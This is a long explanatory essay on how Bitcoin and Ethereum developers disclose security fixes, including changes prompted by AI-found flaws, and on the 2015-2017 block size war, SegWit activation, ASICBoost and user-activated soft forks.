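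The Geth team later set a timetable for disclosing silent fixes. The team would reveal that a release contained a security fix four to eight weeks after the release, and publish the details another four to eight weeks later.

For a related memory flaw in August 2021, the Geth team instead announced the fix in advance. Guido Vranken, a security researcher, had found the flaw while auditing software for another blockchain. On 18 August, the team said that it would release a fix for a serious flaw on 24 August, so that operators could set aside time to upgrade, but it did not describe the flaw. Version 1.10.8 came out on schedule, and on 27 August somebody exploited the flaw on the main network. According to news reports at the time, more than half of Ethereum's nodes were running vulnerable versions. Most of the mining power had upgraded, however, so the valid chain stayed ahead and only a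 few pools mined on the wrong one. In its post-mortem, the team called the advance announcement a dangerous decision in hindsight and said it was unlikely to do the same again.

Almost four months passed after the silent fix before anyone triggered the flaw, compared with three days after the announced one. Two cases aren't enough to tell how much of that difference the announcement caused, because luck partly determines when someone stumbles on a flaw. But the announcement also persuaded most miners to upgrade within three days, and if they hadn't, the invalid chain could have become the longer one. The silent fix gave miners who upgrade routinely more time to do so, but it hurt a large company that didn't.

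In 2018, Bitcoin Core developers avoided part of this trade-off by privately contacting a mining pool before publishing the patch. Developers can do this only if they know whom to contact, and whoever they contact gets a head start over everyone else.

### Bitcoin Core's timetable for disclosure

Until 2024 Bitcoin Core had no consistent rule for revealing flaws it had fixed, and it left many old ones undisclosed. In July 2024 Poinsot, writing for a group of six contributors, admitted that the project had "historically done a poor job" of this. Many users thought Bitcoin Core never had bugs, so they saw little risk in running old versions. The group hoped that a predictable process would correct this impression and encourage researchers to report flaws privately.

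Under the new policy, the delay depends on severity. The examples below come from Bitcoin Core's *Security Advisories*. A version reaches end of life when the project stops issuing fixes for it.

| Severity | Example | When Bitcoin Core publishes the details |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A flaw that crashes a node only if its owner has turned on an optional feature | Two weeks after a release with the fix |
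| Medium | Another node announces a block and then withholds it, delaying the victim by up to ten minutes | Two weeks after the last vulnerable version reaches end of life, about a year after the fix |
| High | A remote crash that could take many nodes offline | The same as for medium severity |
| Critical | Inflation, as in 2018, or a network-wide chain split, as in 2013 | No fixed timetable |

Two weeks before publishing details, Bitcoin Core announces how many flaws it will disclose and how severe they are. Moving a flaw up one severity level can extend its secrecy from two weeks to a year. In October 2025 the project had announced five low-severity disclosures when it reclassified one as medium. Poinsot (2025) published the other four in *Public disclosure of 4 Bitcoin Core security advisories* and postponed the fifth.

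The policy leaves out critical flaws because the group thinks each would probably need its own procedure. Developers who found another inflation bug would have to improvise, as they did in 2018.

One example of the long embargo is a high-severity flaw that Cory Fields reported in November 2024. A node checking a specially crafted block could read memory it had already released (Bitcoin Optech, 2026). An attacker with enough hash power to produce such a block could crash other nodes and, according to The Block's *Bitcoin Core quietly patched high-severity memory bug months before public disclosure* (2026), might have been able to run code on them. The flaw had been in the software since 2017.

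Four days after Fields found the flaw, Wuille proposed a fix titled "Improve parallel script validation error debug logging". According to Protos' *Bitcoin bug allowed miners to run code on other people’s nodes*, the description was deliberately dull to make the change look like routine maintenance. The fix shipped in version 29.0 in April 2025. Goegge (2026) made the flaw public in *Public disclosure of one high severity Bitcoin Core advisory (CVE-2024-52911)* on 5 May 2026, two weeks after the last vulnerable versions reached end of life.

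The Block cites an estimate that about 43% of nodes may still have been running vulnerable versions when the details came out. That is roughly the share to expect about 55 weeks after a release if the median operator takes 40 weeks to upgrade. A year of secrecy had let operators upgrade more than half of the nodes before attackers could read about the flaw. Since the fix looked like a logging change, many of the other operators had probably seen no reason to install it.

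Disguised fixes also mislead people who maintain other versions of the software. If a change doesn't look like a security fix, maintainers who copy only the important changes into their own versions may leave it out. Yves-Alexis Perez raised this objection on an open-source security mailing list, in a message quoted in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Ruano Rincón, 2026).

### When anyone can find the same flaw

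A long embargo only makes sense if outsiders are unlikely to find the flaw themselves. If they have a 1% chance of finding it each week, the probability that it stays secret for a year is 0.99⁵², or about 59%. If the chance is 10% a week, that probability falls to 0.9⁵², or about 0.4%, but the flaw still has an 81% chance of staying secret for two weeks. As flaws become easier to find, a year-long embargo stops being useful well before a short one does.

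AI models have made many flaws easier to find. When Filippo Valsorda led the security team for the programming language Go, he taught new members to give confidential reports special treatment because the reporter was offering rare knowledge. He withdrew that advice in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026). Language models are now as good as almost any security researcher, and attackers can run them as easily as maintainers can. The hard part is working out which suspected flaws are real, and Valsorda thinks attackers probably have the same difficulty.

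Willy Tarreau, a veteran Linux developer, argues in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) that embargoes now work against security, because users remain exposed to anyone who happens to find the same problem while the maintainers wait. Attackers don't need the strongest model, since they can run a small one repeatedly. Tarreau now removes unnecessary detail from the description of a fix, adds the fix to the code and issues a release.

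This reasoning suits software whose users install updates within days. It fits Bitcoin less well, because immediate disclosure leaves half of the operators exposed to a published flaw for most of a year. Whether that makes them worse off depends on whether attackers would have found the flaw anyway, so a developer needs to judge both how easy the flaw is to find and how much harm it could do.

Bitcoin Core added this test to its policy in October 2026. When it rates a flaw "easily discoverable", for instance because a simple AI prompt can find it, the project adds the fix to its supported versions and publishes an advisory as soon as the corrected releases are available. The index of the Bitcoin Development Mailinglist lists the policy update on 22 October. Six days later, the project announced four releases. Less than three hours after the first, it announced three advisories for easily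 discoverable flaws.

A flaw disclosed on 20 November shows how the change affects operators. On 8 July Project Loupe, which uses language models to scan open-source Bitcoin code, reported that a single attacker could make a node stop responding for more than a dozen seconds at a time. *Bitcoin Core Node-Stall Bug Leaves 29.x Users Without a Fix* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes the attack. Nodes announce new transactions to one another in messages with up to 50,000 entries, and vulnerable versions did not skip repeated entries, so an attacker could list one transaction 50,000 times. If the node was still waiting for an earlier transaction that the listed one depended on, it repeated a slow check for every entry and stopped responding to all other nodes until it finished. The flaw, CVE-2026-117348, did not affect the consensus rules or anyone's money.

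Developers added the fix to the main code on 6 August and first released it on 27 October, in version 32.1. Versions 30.5 and 31.3 followed on 20 November, the day of the disclosure. Bitcoin Core rated the flaw medium, so under the 2024 rules the details would have stayed secret for about another year. But anyone watching the code could have seen the fix 106 days before it reached versions 30 and 31, a long time for a flaw that an automated scan had found. Version 29 reached end of life on 27 October and will never get the fix, so its users learned of the flaw at the same time as potential attackers and have to move to a newer major version.

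For a flaw that only stalls nodes and puts nobody's money at risk, this is a minor drawback. A temporary failure can do more harm in programs built on top of Bitcoin. On 27 August 2026 a post on the developer forum Delving Bitcoin disclosed that a flood of pings, the short messages that programs send to check a connection, could crash Core Lightning. This is a client for the Lightning Network, in which two people exchange many payments privately and record only the final balance on the blockchain. If one of them tries to settle with an outdated balance, the other must be online to object within a limited time. Someone who can keep a Lightning node offline for long enough may therefore be able to steal from its owner.

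### Weaknesses in cryptography that Bitcoin did not find

In all these cases, whoever found the flaw told the people who could fix it. Bitcoin and Ethereum also depend on cryptography that their developers did not invent, and in December 2026 those developers learned that two AI companies knew of weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) wrote that researchers at each company had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported them to the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public.

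The statement does not name the affected algorithms, and the companies will not publish their methods (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). The omission matters to Bitcoin and Ethereum because their owners authorise payments with digital signatures based on the mathematics of elliptic curves. Anyone who could forge these signatures could spend other people's money. The statement does not indicate whether elliptic curves are affected (The Rupture Brief, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always*).

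Earlier that week, on 2 December, the US National Security Agency called the discoveries a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information, but the same day it and two other federal bodies said in a joint statement that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Bitcoin fell from about $59,600 to about $43,200 in the four days to 5 December. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) and The Rupture Brief report the fall in price but no response from Bitcoin's or Ethereum's developers.

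The developers would have little to respond to until someone told them which algorithms are weak. But they had spent most of the year discussing how to replace Bitcoin's signatures, mainly because of the threat from future quantum computers. The mailing list's index for 2026 includes a long discussion in February about letting Bitcoin switch between signature algorithms, one in April about disabling the current algorithms, and a draft in November for a new type of address. That draft uses one of the US government's post-quantum standards, which the companies say the weaknesses do not affect.

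None of the methods for hiding a fix would help much with a new signature system, which developers could not pass off as an improvement to debug logging. Installing a new client would not be enough to protect anyone's money, because Bitcoin would need a soft fork to add the new signatures and every owner would then have to move their coins to an address that uses them. If developers later disabled the old signatures to stop thieves, they would also freeze the coins of owners who had not moved them in time. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027. Even if Bitcoin's developers had released a finished client on the day of the statement, at the usual pace half of the nodes would not have installed it by September.

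## The block size war of 2015 to 2017

In December 2015 Bitcoin's developers published a repair for a known flaw, but the network did not adopt it until August 2017. The flaw, transaction malleability, let a stranger change a payment's identifier on its way to a miner. Hardly anyone objected to fixing it. But the repair, Segregated Witness (SegWit), also made room for more transactions in each block, and Bitcoin's miners, companies and developers were already fighting over block size.

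### Cheap payments or cheap nodes

Nakamoto limited blocks to 1 MB in September 2010 as a temporary defence against spam, according to Bitcoin Institute's *The block-size war (2015–2017)*. At 400 bytes per transaction, the limit allows 2,500 transactions every ten minutes, or about four per second worldwide. Once blocks are full, people have to outbid one another for space, and fees rise.

Each side later wrote a history of the dispute. Jonathan Bier's *The Blocksize War* favours small blocks, and *Hijacking Bitcoin*, by the early Bitcoin investor Roger Ver and Steve Patterson, favours big ones. Buterin (2024), who had supported moderately bigger blocks, reviewed both books in *Some reflections on the Bitcoin block size war*.

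The "big blockers" pointed out that Nakamoto's paper calls Bitcoin electronic cash, and that high fees make cash useless for small purchases. The paper also explains how people can confirm their own payments without checking the whole chain, so not everyone needs a node. Their opponents wanted small payments to move to the Lightning Network, which barely existed at the time. Ver argues that even then, Bitcoin would need bigger blocks to bring hundreds of millions of people onto Lightning. Lightning users also have to be online to receive money and must check the chain regularly for theft, so Ver expected most of them to leave this to a company.

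The "small blockers" worried about the cost of running a node. If blocks become too large for ordinary computers to handle, only companies can tell whether miners are obeying the rules, and a few companies and miners could then change the rules among themselves. In Bier's account, small blockers cared even more about how such decisions were made than about block size. They thought hard forks should be rare and have very broad support.

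Andresen, a big blocker, answered some of these worries in the proposal *BIP 101* (2015). The number of nodes was already falling, but Andresen thought this was mainly because people preferred convenient wallet apps. Andresen also argued that more users could mean more nodes in more countries. *Reflections Upon Bitcoin's Block Size Debate* (2026) describes how Lopp started as a big blocker but joined the small blockers in 2016, while running blockchain infrastructure for the company BitGo. That work persuaded Lopp that if specialist engineers struggled to keep up with busy blockchains, ordinary users would not be able to.

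Buterin would have split the burden between the two groups. If demand grew a hundredfold, blocks could become ten times as big and fees ten times as high. Neither side took up this kind of compromise. Buterin blames the big blockers more, because they moved from asking for a specific larger limit to rejecting almost any limit.

### How SegWit repairs malleability

Before SegWit, a transaction's identifier was a hash of the whole transaction, including its signatures. But more than one signature can be valid for the same payment. If (*r*, *s*) is a valid signature on Bitcoin's elliptic curve, so is (*r*, *n* − *s*), where *n* is a constant. Anyone who saw a payment in transit could replace one signature with the other. The money still went to the right person, but under a different identifier, so software looking for the original one might treat the payment as failed.

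Malleability was a bigger problem for Lightning. Suppose Alice and Bob are putting money into a joint account that neither can spend from alone. Before paying in, they need a signed refund transaction in case one of them disappears. The refund has to name the deposit by its identifier, which depends on signatures they have not yet exchanged. If Alice signs the deposit first, Bob can complete it and refuse to sign the refund, which locks up Alice's money.

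*BIP 141* (Lombrozo, Lau and Wuille, 2015) solved this by moving signatures into a separate structure, the witness, which is not used to calculate the transaction's identifier. Alice and Bob can then calculate the deposit's identifier and sign the refund before either signs the deposit. The miner places a second hash, which covers the signatures, in the block's first transaction so that nobody can alter the signatures later.

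SegWit is a soft fork because old nodes never receive the witness. They treat coins at a SegWit address as spendable by anyone, so they accept any spend. Upgraded nodes also require a valid signature. The repair is optional for each user, since it protects only payments from SegWit addresses.

The new rules also changed how nodes measure a block. If *B* is the size of a block without its witness data and *T* is its total size, its weight is 3*B* + *T*, which may not exceed 4,000,000. A byte of signature therefore counts a quarter as much as any other byte. If witness data makes up a fraction *w* of the block, then *B* = (1 − *w*)*T*, and the largest possible block is

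*T* = 4 / (4 − 3*w*) MB.

With no witness data, the block size limit is still 1 MB. It rises to 1.6 MB if half of the block is witness data, and to 2 MB if two thirds is. Old nodes receive only the non-witness data, *B*, which never exceeds 1 MB.

Developers could have repaired malleability without this discount by counting signatures in full and keeping the total at 1 MB. By including the discount, they offered big blockers some extra capacity without a hard fork. But they also made SegWit a rival to the larger increase that big blockers wanted, and gave them a reason to hold back the repair for leverage.

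### Three attempts at bigger blocks

In August 2015 Hearn released Bitcoin XT, a modified copy of Bitcoin Core that implemented BIP 101. The proposal would have raised the block size limit to 8 MB in January 2016 and then doubled it every two years, to about 8 gigabytes in 2036. The hard fork would have taken effect at least two weeks after miners marked 750 of 1,000 consecutive blocks to show support. Andresen chose the 75% threshold so that one large mining pool could not veto the increase.

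Because nodes would keep checking the latest 1,000 blocks, a lucky run of blocks could have triggered the change with less than 75% support. Bitcoin Magazine cited an estimate that just over two thirds of the hash power might have been enough after a couple of years. XT never came close to that level of support. Bitcoin Institute puts XT's peak at about 1,000 nodes. Lopp, an engineer, ran one of them, and an attacker knocked Lopp's home internet connection offline for most of a day. In January 2016 Hearn declared Bitcoin a failure and sold all their coins.

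Bitcoin Classic, released the next month, would have raised the limit to only 2 MB. Under *BIP 109*, which set out its rules, the change needed the same 750 blocks and then a 28-day grace period. Andresen presented the draft on the Bitcoin Development Mailinglist and asked people not to argue about whether a hard fork was a good idea. Bitcoin Institute reports that only about 6% of blocks ever signalled for Classic. In November 2016, Luke Dashjr (luke-jr) wrote in *Update BIP 109 status Draft->Rejected* that all its proponents seemed to agree it was dead.

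Classic's developers then made their client compatible with Bitcoin Unlimited, which let each miner choose the largest block it would accept. Unlimited's supporters said the market would set the block size. Buterin thought this stretched the idea of a market too far, and argued against it at the time. According to Bitcoin Institute, Unlimited peaked at about 40% of blocks and never reached the large majority needed for a clean hard fork.

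Big blockers also overlooked a technical danger for a long time. After a hard fork that raised the limit, upgraded nodes would switch back to the original chain if it ever accumulated more proof of work, and discard the chain of bigger blocks. Developers can prevent this with "wipeout protection", a rule that makes upgraded nodes reject the original chain. Buterin, who agreed with big blockers on the main question, criticises them for leaving it out and for serious security flaws in their clients.

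### The Hong Kong agreement

Classic's one effect was to bring miners and Bitcoin Core developers into negotiations. On 21 February 2016, mining companies responsible for more than 80% of recent blocks met five Core developers in Hong Kong. They talked for more than 18 hours, according to Gord's *Bitcoin Miners and Core Developers Release SegWit, Hard Fork Agreement*. The developers promised to propose a hard fork within three months of SegWit's release. The fork would allow each block about 2 MB of data besides signatures, and no more than 4 MB in total. In return, the miners agreed to run only software compatible with Bitcoin Core.

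The five developers could not promise that anyone would adopt their proposal. The statement said the hard fork would need "broad support across the entire Bitcoin community", and most of Bitcoin Core's contributors had not attended the meeting.

Nine months later, Bitcoin Magazine's *The Status of the ‘Hong Kong Hard Fork’* reported that work had slowed. Several developers thought the large pool F2Pool had already broken the agreement by failing to stick to compatible software. Peter Todd, one of the five, said this had made it impossible to recruit other developers, and that miners had shown little interest anyway. F2Pool's co-founder, Wang (2017), however, wrote in *Hard fork proposal from last week's meeting* that in Hong Kong they had suggested a carefully prepared hard fork, which the developers had immediately rejected.

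The developers were considering a design called a soft-hardfork. Miners would produce only empty blocks under the old rules and put all payments in larger attached blocks that only upgraded nodes could see. Nobody could lose money on an abandoned chain, because nobody could make or receive payments there. But users who disliked the change could no longer resist it by keeping their old software. The developers therefore wanted coin owners to vote on it first, with votes weighted by the number of coins held.

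### How 5% of miners could block SegWit

Bitcoin Core released SegWit in late October 2016. Miners could signal support for it from 15 November, under the procedure in *BIP 9* (Wuille, Todd and colleagues, 2015). Nodes counted signals in separate periods of 2,016 blocks, about two weeks each. If at least 1,916 blocks (95%) in a period signalled support, SegWit would lock in and take effect one period later. If no period reached that threshold within a year, the attempt would fail.

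Developers chose the 95% threshold for safety. In the mailing-list discussion *Version bits with timeout and delay* (2015), Timón argued that it would produce fewer discarded blocks than a lower threshold. Bitcoin Core (2016) told miners that a signal meant they were ready to check the new rules. But a miner could be ready and still refuse to signal. Once miners had reasons to refuse, signaling became a vote in which just over 5% could block a change that the rest supported.

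In any one period, 101 blocks without a signal were enough to stop SegWit. A pool with 5% of the hash power would find about that many per period on average. If every other miner signalled throughout the year, that pool would probably fall short within weeks and lose its veto. With 6%, it would have a roughly even chance of blocking SegWit in all 26 periods, and with 7%, a chance of more than 99%. IBTimes UK reported that in early 2016 the five largest pools together had over 75% of the hash power, an average of more than 15% each.

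Low miner support, as well as the activation threshold, held SegWit back. Mike Belshe, BitGo's chief executive, later recalled that only about 30% of miners supported SegWit in May 2017. At that level, SegWit would also have missed the 75% threshold that big blockers had chosen for XT.

### Why did miners hold back?

After an industry meeting in early 2017, Lopp reported in *Statoshi’s Satoshi Roundtable Review* that Chinese miners seemed ambivalent about both SegWit and Bitcoin Unlimited because they had been given a lot of conflicting information for years. Few miners attended the meeting, so most of this account came through intermediaries.

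Bitmain, the largest maker of mining machines, gave a political reason. In *Regarding Recent Allegations and Smear Campaigns*, it said it wanted to fix malleability and supported Lightning. It said it had backed SegWit as part of the Hong Kong agreement, which also called for larger blocks, but no longer expected those to happen.

Bitmain was responding to Maxwell's accusation that someone had a hidden financial motive. Maxwell's *Inhibiting a covert attack on the Bitcoin POW function* (2017) described a patented shortcut, ASICBoost, that could cut a miner's energy costs by up to 30%, though 20% was more likely in practice.

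The shortcut lets miners reuse part of the work of hashing block headers. The hash function processes the 80-byte header in two pieces, the first 64 bytes and the remaining 16. Part of the work on the second piece depends only on those 16 bytes, so a miner with several headers that differ in the first piece but share the second can do that part once for all of them.

The second piece includes the last 32 bits of a hash that summarises all the block's transactions. The miner therefore needs different sets or orderings of transactions whose summaries end in the same 32 bits. 2¹⁶ summaries form about 2³¹ pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 2³² chance of matching, so matches are not hard to find.

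A miner can produce that many summaries with little computation by treating the transactions as two halves, because the summary is a hash of a left half and a right half. With 256 versions of each half, the miner gets 256 × 256 = 2¹⁶ combinations, each requiring only one more hash. SegWit interferes with this because the first transaction, in the left half, has to contain a hash that also covers the right half. Every change to the right half then requires a change to the left, so the miner can no longer combine the halves freely.

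Maxwell wrote that reverse engineering had found this ability in a mining chip from a major manufacturer. Maxwell estimated that a miner with half the hash power and a 30% advantage could gain up to $100 million a year. Maxwell did not name Bitmain, but the company confirmed that its chips supported ASICBoost and said it had used the method only on Bitcoin's test network. In the same discussion, Mizrahi (2017) pointed out that outsiders could not verify this claim.

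Bitmain also argued that the accusation made no sense, because the bigger blocks it wanted would make matches harder to find. This defence is weak, because bigger blocks would add little work. Miners summarise transactions in a tree of hashes, which needs only one more level when the number of transactions doubles.

But SegWit would not have ended the secret method completely either. Under BIP 141, a block with no witness data does not need the extra hash. A miner could have kept using the shortcut by leaving out every SegWit payment, though it would have lost the fees and its blocks would have looked suspicious. That is presumably why Maxwell proposed requiring the hash in every block for a limited time. If ASICBoost was behind the opposition, this rule would have removed the motive whether or not SegWit took effect.

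Lopp believes the accusation and considers Bitmain the only participant with dishonest motives. The evidence shows that Bitmain could have used the shortcut and would have had a reason to oppose SegWit, but not that it used the shortcut. One company's motive also does not explain why around 70% of the hash power withheld support for SegWit. Seven weeks after Maxwell's post, Bitmain backed an agreement that included SegWit. It may have done so because it had wanted larger blocks all along, or because the accusation had made it too risky to use the shortcut secretly.

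### The New York Agreement and BIP 91

By then miners also faced a deadline. *BIP 148* (Fry, 2017) had proposed that from 1 August users' nodes reject every block that did not signal for SegWit.

On 23 May 2017, more than 50 companies published the New York Agreement, a plan to activate SegWit with 80% of the hash power and then raise the block size by hard fork within six months. CoinDesk's *Bitcoin's New Scaling 'Agreement'* reported that the companies claimed the support of 83% of miners. The plan became known as SegWit2x.

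No Bitcoin Core developer attended the meeting, and Bitmain said the project's representatives had declined an invitation. According to Bitcoin Magazine's *DCG’s Bitcoin Scaling Proposal and What it Needs to Succeed*, the signatories disagreed about what they had signed. Some expected SegWit first and a hard fork later, others expected both at once, and a few expected the hard fork first.

Many nodes already had software that would activate SegWit only if 95% of blocks signalled for it, so a new version with an 80% threshold would not have worked with them. *BIP 91* (2017) describes a workaround by James Hilliard, an engineer at Bitmain. Miners would first signal for a temporary rule, which needed 269 of 336 blocks, or 80% over a little more than two days. After another 336 blocks, miners enforcing the rule would reject any block that did not signal for SegWit. Existing nodes would then count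 nearly 100% support on that chain, enough to activate SegWit.

BIP 91 showed that the 5% veto had always depended on the majority's consent. Miners who withheld their signal could block SegWit only while other miners built on their blocks. Hilliard pointed out that any stable majority of the hash power could have discarded those blocks. A narrow majority, however, would have risked a longer chain split. An early version of Hilliard's code, *Implement BIP91 Reduced threshold Segwit MASF* (2017), used a 65% threshold.

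Support for BIP 91 reached nearly 100% on 21 July, according to Fortune's *Bitcoin Averts Split Into Two Currencies* (2017). SegWit took effect on 24 August at block 481,824, twenty months after its publication. Belshe credited SegWit2x with breaking the deadlock, but Bitcoin Institute writes that most observers credit the deadline in BIP 148.

### Bitcoin Cash and the end of SegWit2x

Some big blockers split from Bitcoin without waiting for the second half of the agreement. In June, Bitmain had published a plan to start a separate chain if BIP 148 took effect, and a group of miners and developers turned that plan into Bitcoin Cash. The new chain split off on 1 August, after block 478,558, with a block size limit of 8 MB and without SegWit.

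Unlike XT and Classic, Bitcoin Cash did not need to win over most of Bitcoin's miners. Its developers changed the difficulty rules so that a small amount of hash power could keep adding blocks to the chain. They also changed how owners sign transactions, so that nobody could copy a payment from one chain to the other. Everyone who held bitcoins before the split had the same number of coins on both chains. Two weeks later, the new currency's market value was about a tenth of Bitcoin's (Nakamura, 2017, *Bitcoin’s Next Battle May Already Be Looming*).

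The hard fork in the New York Agreement was due in mid-November, at block 494,784. Support began to weaken in October, when F2Pool withdrew, but Morris (2017) reported in *Bitcoin’s Big Compromise Is Unravelling As a Contentious Upgrade Threatens to Split* that more than 85% of miners were still signalling for the fork. Bitcoin Core's developers said the fork would create an alternative currency. According to Bitcoin Institute, several large exchanges indicated they would keep calling the original chain Bitcoin, however much hash power left it.

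On 8 November Belshe cancelled the hard fork in an email that five other leading supporters also signed, including Bitmain's Jihan Wu. Bitcoin Magazine's *NO2X* quotes his explanation that "we have not built sufficient consensus for a clean blocksize upgrade". In *Segwit2x Final Steps* (2017), a participant called bitPico replied that they would carry out the fork anyway and claimed to control 30% of the network's hash power. Bitcoin Institute records no organised attempt at a 2 MB hard fork since.

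An 80% threshold had been enough to bring about SegWit's activation in August, but the SegWit2x hard fork did not go ahead in November despite 85% support. Nodes running old software followed the SegWit chain automatically, but they would have rejected the first SegWit2x block over the old size limit. Miners could signal for SegWit2x for free, but mining on its chain would have meant paying for electricity to earn coins that exchanges might not sell as Bitcoin.

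### Who won, and why?

Bier argues that users won because miners and companies, despite their money and hash power, could not make people run nodes that accepted bigger blocks or hold the new coin after a split. Ver and Patterson think a small group of insiders captured the project. They accuse Blockstream, a company founded by small blockers, of keeping blocks small so that people would need the payment systems it built on top of Bitcoin. They also accuse forum moderators of suppressing the views of people who wanted bigger blocks.

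Buterin remembers moderators frequently deleting even mild posts that supported bigger blocks, and Bier accepts that big blockers had a legitimate complaint. Lopp was angry about the moderation in 2015 but doubts that it hid the arguments from anyone who cared, since the debate went on for years on Twitter, Facebook and YouTube.

Bier's account has a gap that Buterin noticed during the dispute. Small blockers said users should decide, but never defined who the users were or how to measure what they wanted. Big blockers suggested measuring it by hash power, statements from well-known companies and opinion on social media, but small blockers rejected all three. The companies' meeting in New York looked like a conspiracy to small blockers, but Buterin saw it as an attempt to provide the agreement they kept demanding.

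Buterin's explanation is that the small blockers had nearly all the competent developers. Talented people wanted to work with other talented people, so the imbalance grew, and big blockers put their effort into opposing Bitcoin Core instead of learning to build good software. He calls this a "one-sided competence trap". It accounts well for Classic and Unlimited, but less well for SegWit2x, which its leaders cancelled because too few people supported it.

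The simplest explanation for that failure is that a hard fork needs nearly everyone to act, while its opponents only have to leave their software alone. Nobody knows how many node operators rejected bigger blocks on principle and how many just hadn't changed anything, but both groups' nodes would have enforced the old limit. This gave Bitcoin Core's developers great power to prevent a hard fork, even without formal authority. They had much less power to bring about a change that miners resisted, as the long wait for SegWit had already shown.

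Whether 1 MB was the right limit is still unsettled. Lopp notes that even Bier does not think the small blockers' victory proves they were right about the limit, and that a moderate increase might have kept more merchants. Buterin partly blames rising fees for the decline of a Berlin district where many restaurants once accepted bitcoins. But Bitcoin Cash, which raised the limit, never caught up with Bitcoin and itself split in November 2018.

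## When a deadline set by users moves miners

In early 2017, miners with a little over 5% of Bitcoin's hash power could hold up SegWit, so some of its supporters turned to a user-activated soft fork (UASF). In a UASF, people who run nodes announce a date from which their nodes will enforce a new rule, whether or not miners have agreed to it. SegWit took effect within a month of such a deadline in 2017. In August 2026, supporters of another rule change tried a UASF and ended up on a chain that stalled after two blocks.

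### From a vote to a deadline

The idea came from a pseudonymous developer, shaolinfry (2017), in *Moving towards user activated soft fork activation*, a post to the developers' mailing list. Shaolinfry objected that signalling let a few miners veto a change, and doubted that signals were reliable. Before an earlier soft fork, miners with 95% of the hash power had signalled that they were ready, but miners with about half the hash power were not checking the new rules and built on an invalid block by mistake. According to Bitcoin Magazine, some miners also seemed to be using their signals as a bargaining chip.

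Shaolinfry first suggested a flag day set well in advance. Miners who didn't want the new feature could have ignored it, as long as their blocks didn't break the new rules. BIP 148, which followed in March, was harsher. From 1 August 2017, nodes running it would reject every block that did not signal for SegWit.

### Who loses blocks when the chain splits

Suppose some nodes enforce such a deadline and the rest accept blocks with or without the signal. When a miner produces the first block without it, the enforcing nodes reject that block and wait for one that signals. As in any soft fork, the other nodes switch to the enforcing miners' chain if it later gains more work, but the enforcing nodes never switch to the non-enforcing chain. So only miners on the non-enforcing chain can lose every block they have found since the split.

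The threat depends on how likely the enforcing chain is to take the lead. It starts one block behind, so its miners have to gain two blocks. If their share of the hash power is *p* < 1/2, the chance that they ever do so is (*p*/(1 − *p*))².

| Enforcing share of hash power | Chance of ever taking the lead |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.07% |
| 10% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 18% |
| 40% | 44% |
| 50% or more | Certain |

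These odds assume that *p* stays fixed, but miners can change sides, and each one's best choice depends on what the others will do. Adding a signal to a block takes no extra work. But enforcing nodes accept the block only if every earlier block since the deadline also signalled, so a miner who wants those nodes to accept its blocks must refuse to build on other miners' non-signalling blocks. If most miners refuse, they lose nothing, but a miner who refuses while the majority carries on spends electricity on coins that may be worthless.

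Supporters of a UASF often call enforcing the new rule the safe choice, since only the other side can lose blocks in a reorganisation. orangesurf (2026), in *BIP110 Monitor & Simulator*, pointed out that the enforcing side bears the risk when its miners are a minority. Other miners then have little to fear, and the enforcing nodes cut themselves off from the chain that everyone else uses.

When Lopp asked whether a hostile majority of miners could discard all blocks that followed the new rule, shaolinfry accepted that it could, but expected such an obvious attack to damage confidence in Bitcoin, and with it the miners' own income. Another developer, David Vorick, preferred to call user-activated soft forks "economically forced soft forks", for use when miners clearly opposed the rest of the economy. Edgar (2017), in *Moving towards user activated soft fork activation*, replied that they would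 not work for new features, because miners could discard anything that looked like a SegWit transaction, valid or not. Users who oppose a change can respond with what Ren Crypto Fish and colleagues call a user-resisted soft fork. Just before the count of signalling blocks reaches the threshold, their nodes reject a block that signals for the change.

### Whose nodes count

A miner loses more when an exchange rejects its blocks than when a hobbyist does. Foytik, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Bitcoin Network Resilience Through Critical Scenario Discovery*, tried to measure how much this matters. They ran 1,330 simulated soft-fork disputes on small networks of real Bitcoin Core nodes, with added rules for how pools, exchanges and users choose sides. They gave each participant an economic weight based on the bitcoins it held for itself or others and the volume it handled.

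The enforcing chain lost when less than about half of the economic weight supported the new rule, and always won when more than about 82% did. In between, the result depended on which large pools were committed to each side and how long they could bear losses. In one run, the enforcing chain began with 90% of the hash power but only 7% of the economic weight, and lost. Changing the number of ordinary users' nodes, or how strongly their owners felt, made no difference.

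The last result follows largely from the model's assumptions. The exchanges, custodians and payment companies together had 2,197 times the economic weight of the user nodes, and economic weight was the largest factor in each coin's price. The simulation also limited how far the two coins' prices could diverge, but in real splits the losing coin has fallen much further. The simulation is therefore better evidence about how pools and exchanges affect each other than about whether users matter. Foytik and colleagues note that users who pooled their holdings and acted together would also count as an economic power in the model.

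### BIP 148 in the summer of 2017

Like BIP 91 a few months later, BIP 148 relied on the SegWit software that people had already installed. Nodes running that software would activate SegWit automatically on a chain where every block signalled for it. In *Mandatory activation of segwit deployment*, the text of BIP 148, Fry (2017) hoped that miners would activate SegWit before the deadline and make the rule unnecessary.

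The threat also had a time limit, because the existing attempt to activate SegWit expired on 15 November, 106 days after the 1 August deadline. At the deadline, about 1,300 blocks remained in the current period, and a full period of 2,016 signalling blocks had to follow. With a share *p* of the hash power, enforcing miners would have taken about 9/*p* days to finish the current period. Nodes could then have cut the difficulty by at most three quarters, so the next period would have taken about 3.5/*p* days. Enforcing miners therefore needed about 12% of the hash power to finish in time.

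It is hard to know whether the users behind BIP 148 had enough support. About 30% of blocks signalled for SegWit in May and early June, according to *BIP 148 (UASF)*, an encyclopedia entry. The share of mining power ready to enforce BIP 148 was at most that, and probably much lower, since supporting SegWit did not commit a miner to rejecting other miners' blocks. Node counts would be weak evidence too, because one person can run many nodes cheaply. *An Empirical Study on Governance in Bitcoin's Consensus Evolution* (2023) recounts that Bitcoin Core developers discouraged the plan because it made a chain split more likely. Major exchanges were neutral or opposed, and Ren Crypto Fish and colleagues conclude that the BIP 148 client had minimal impact.

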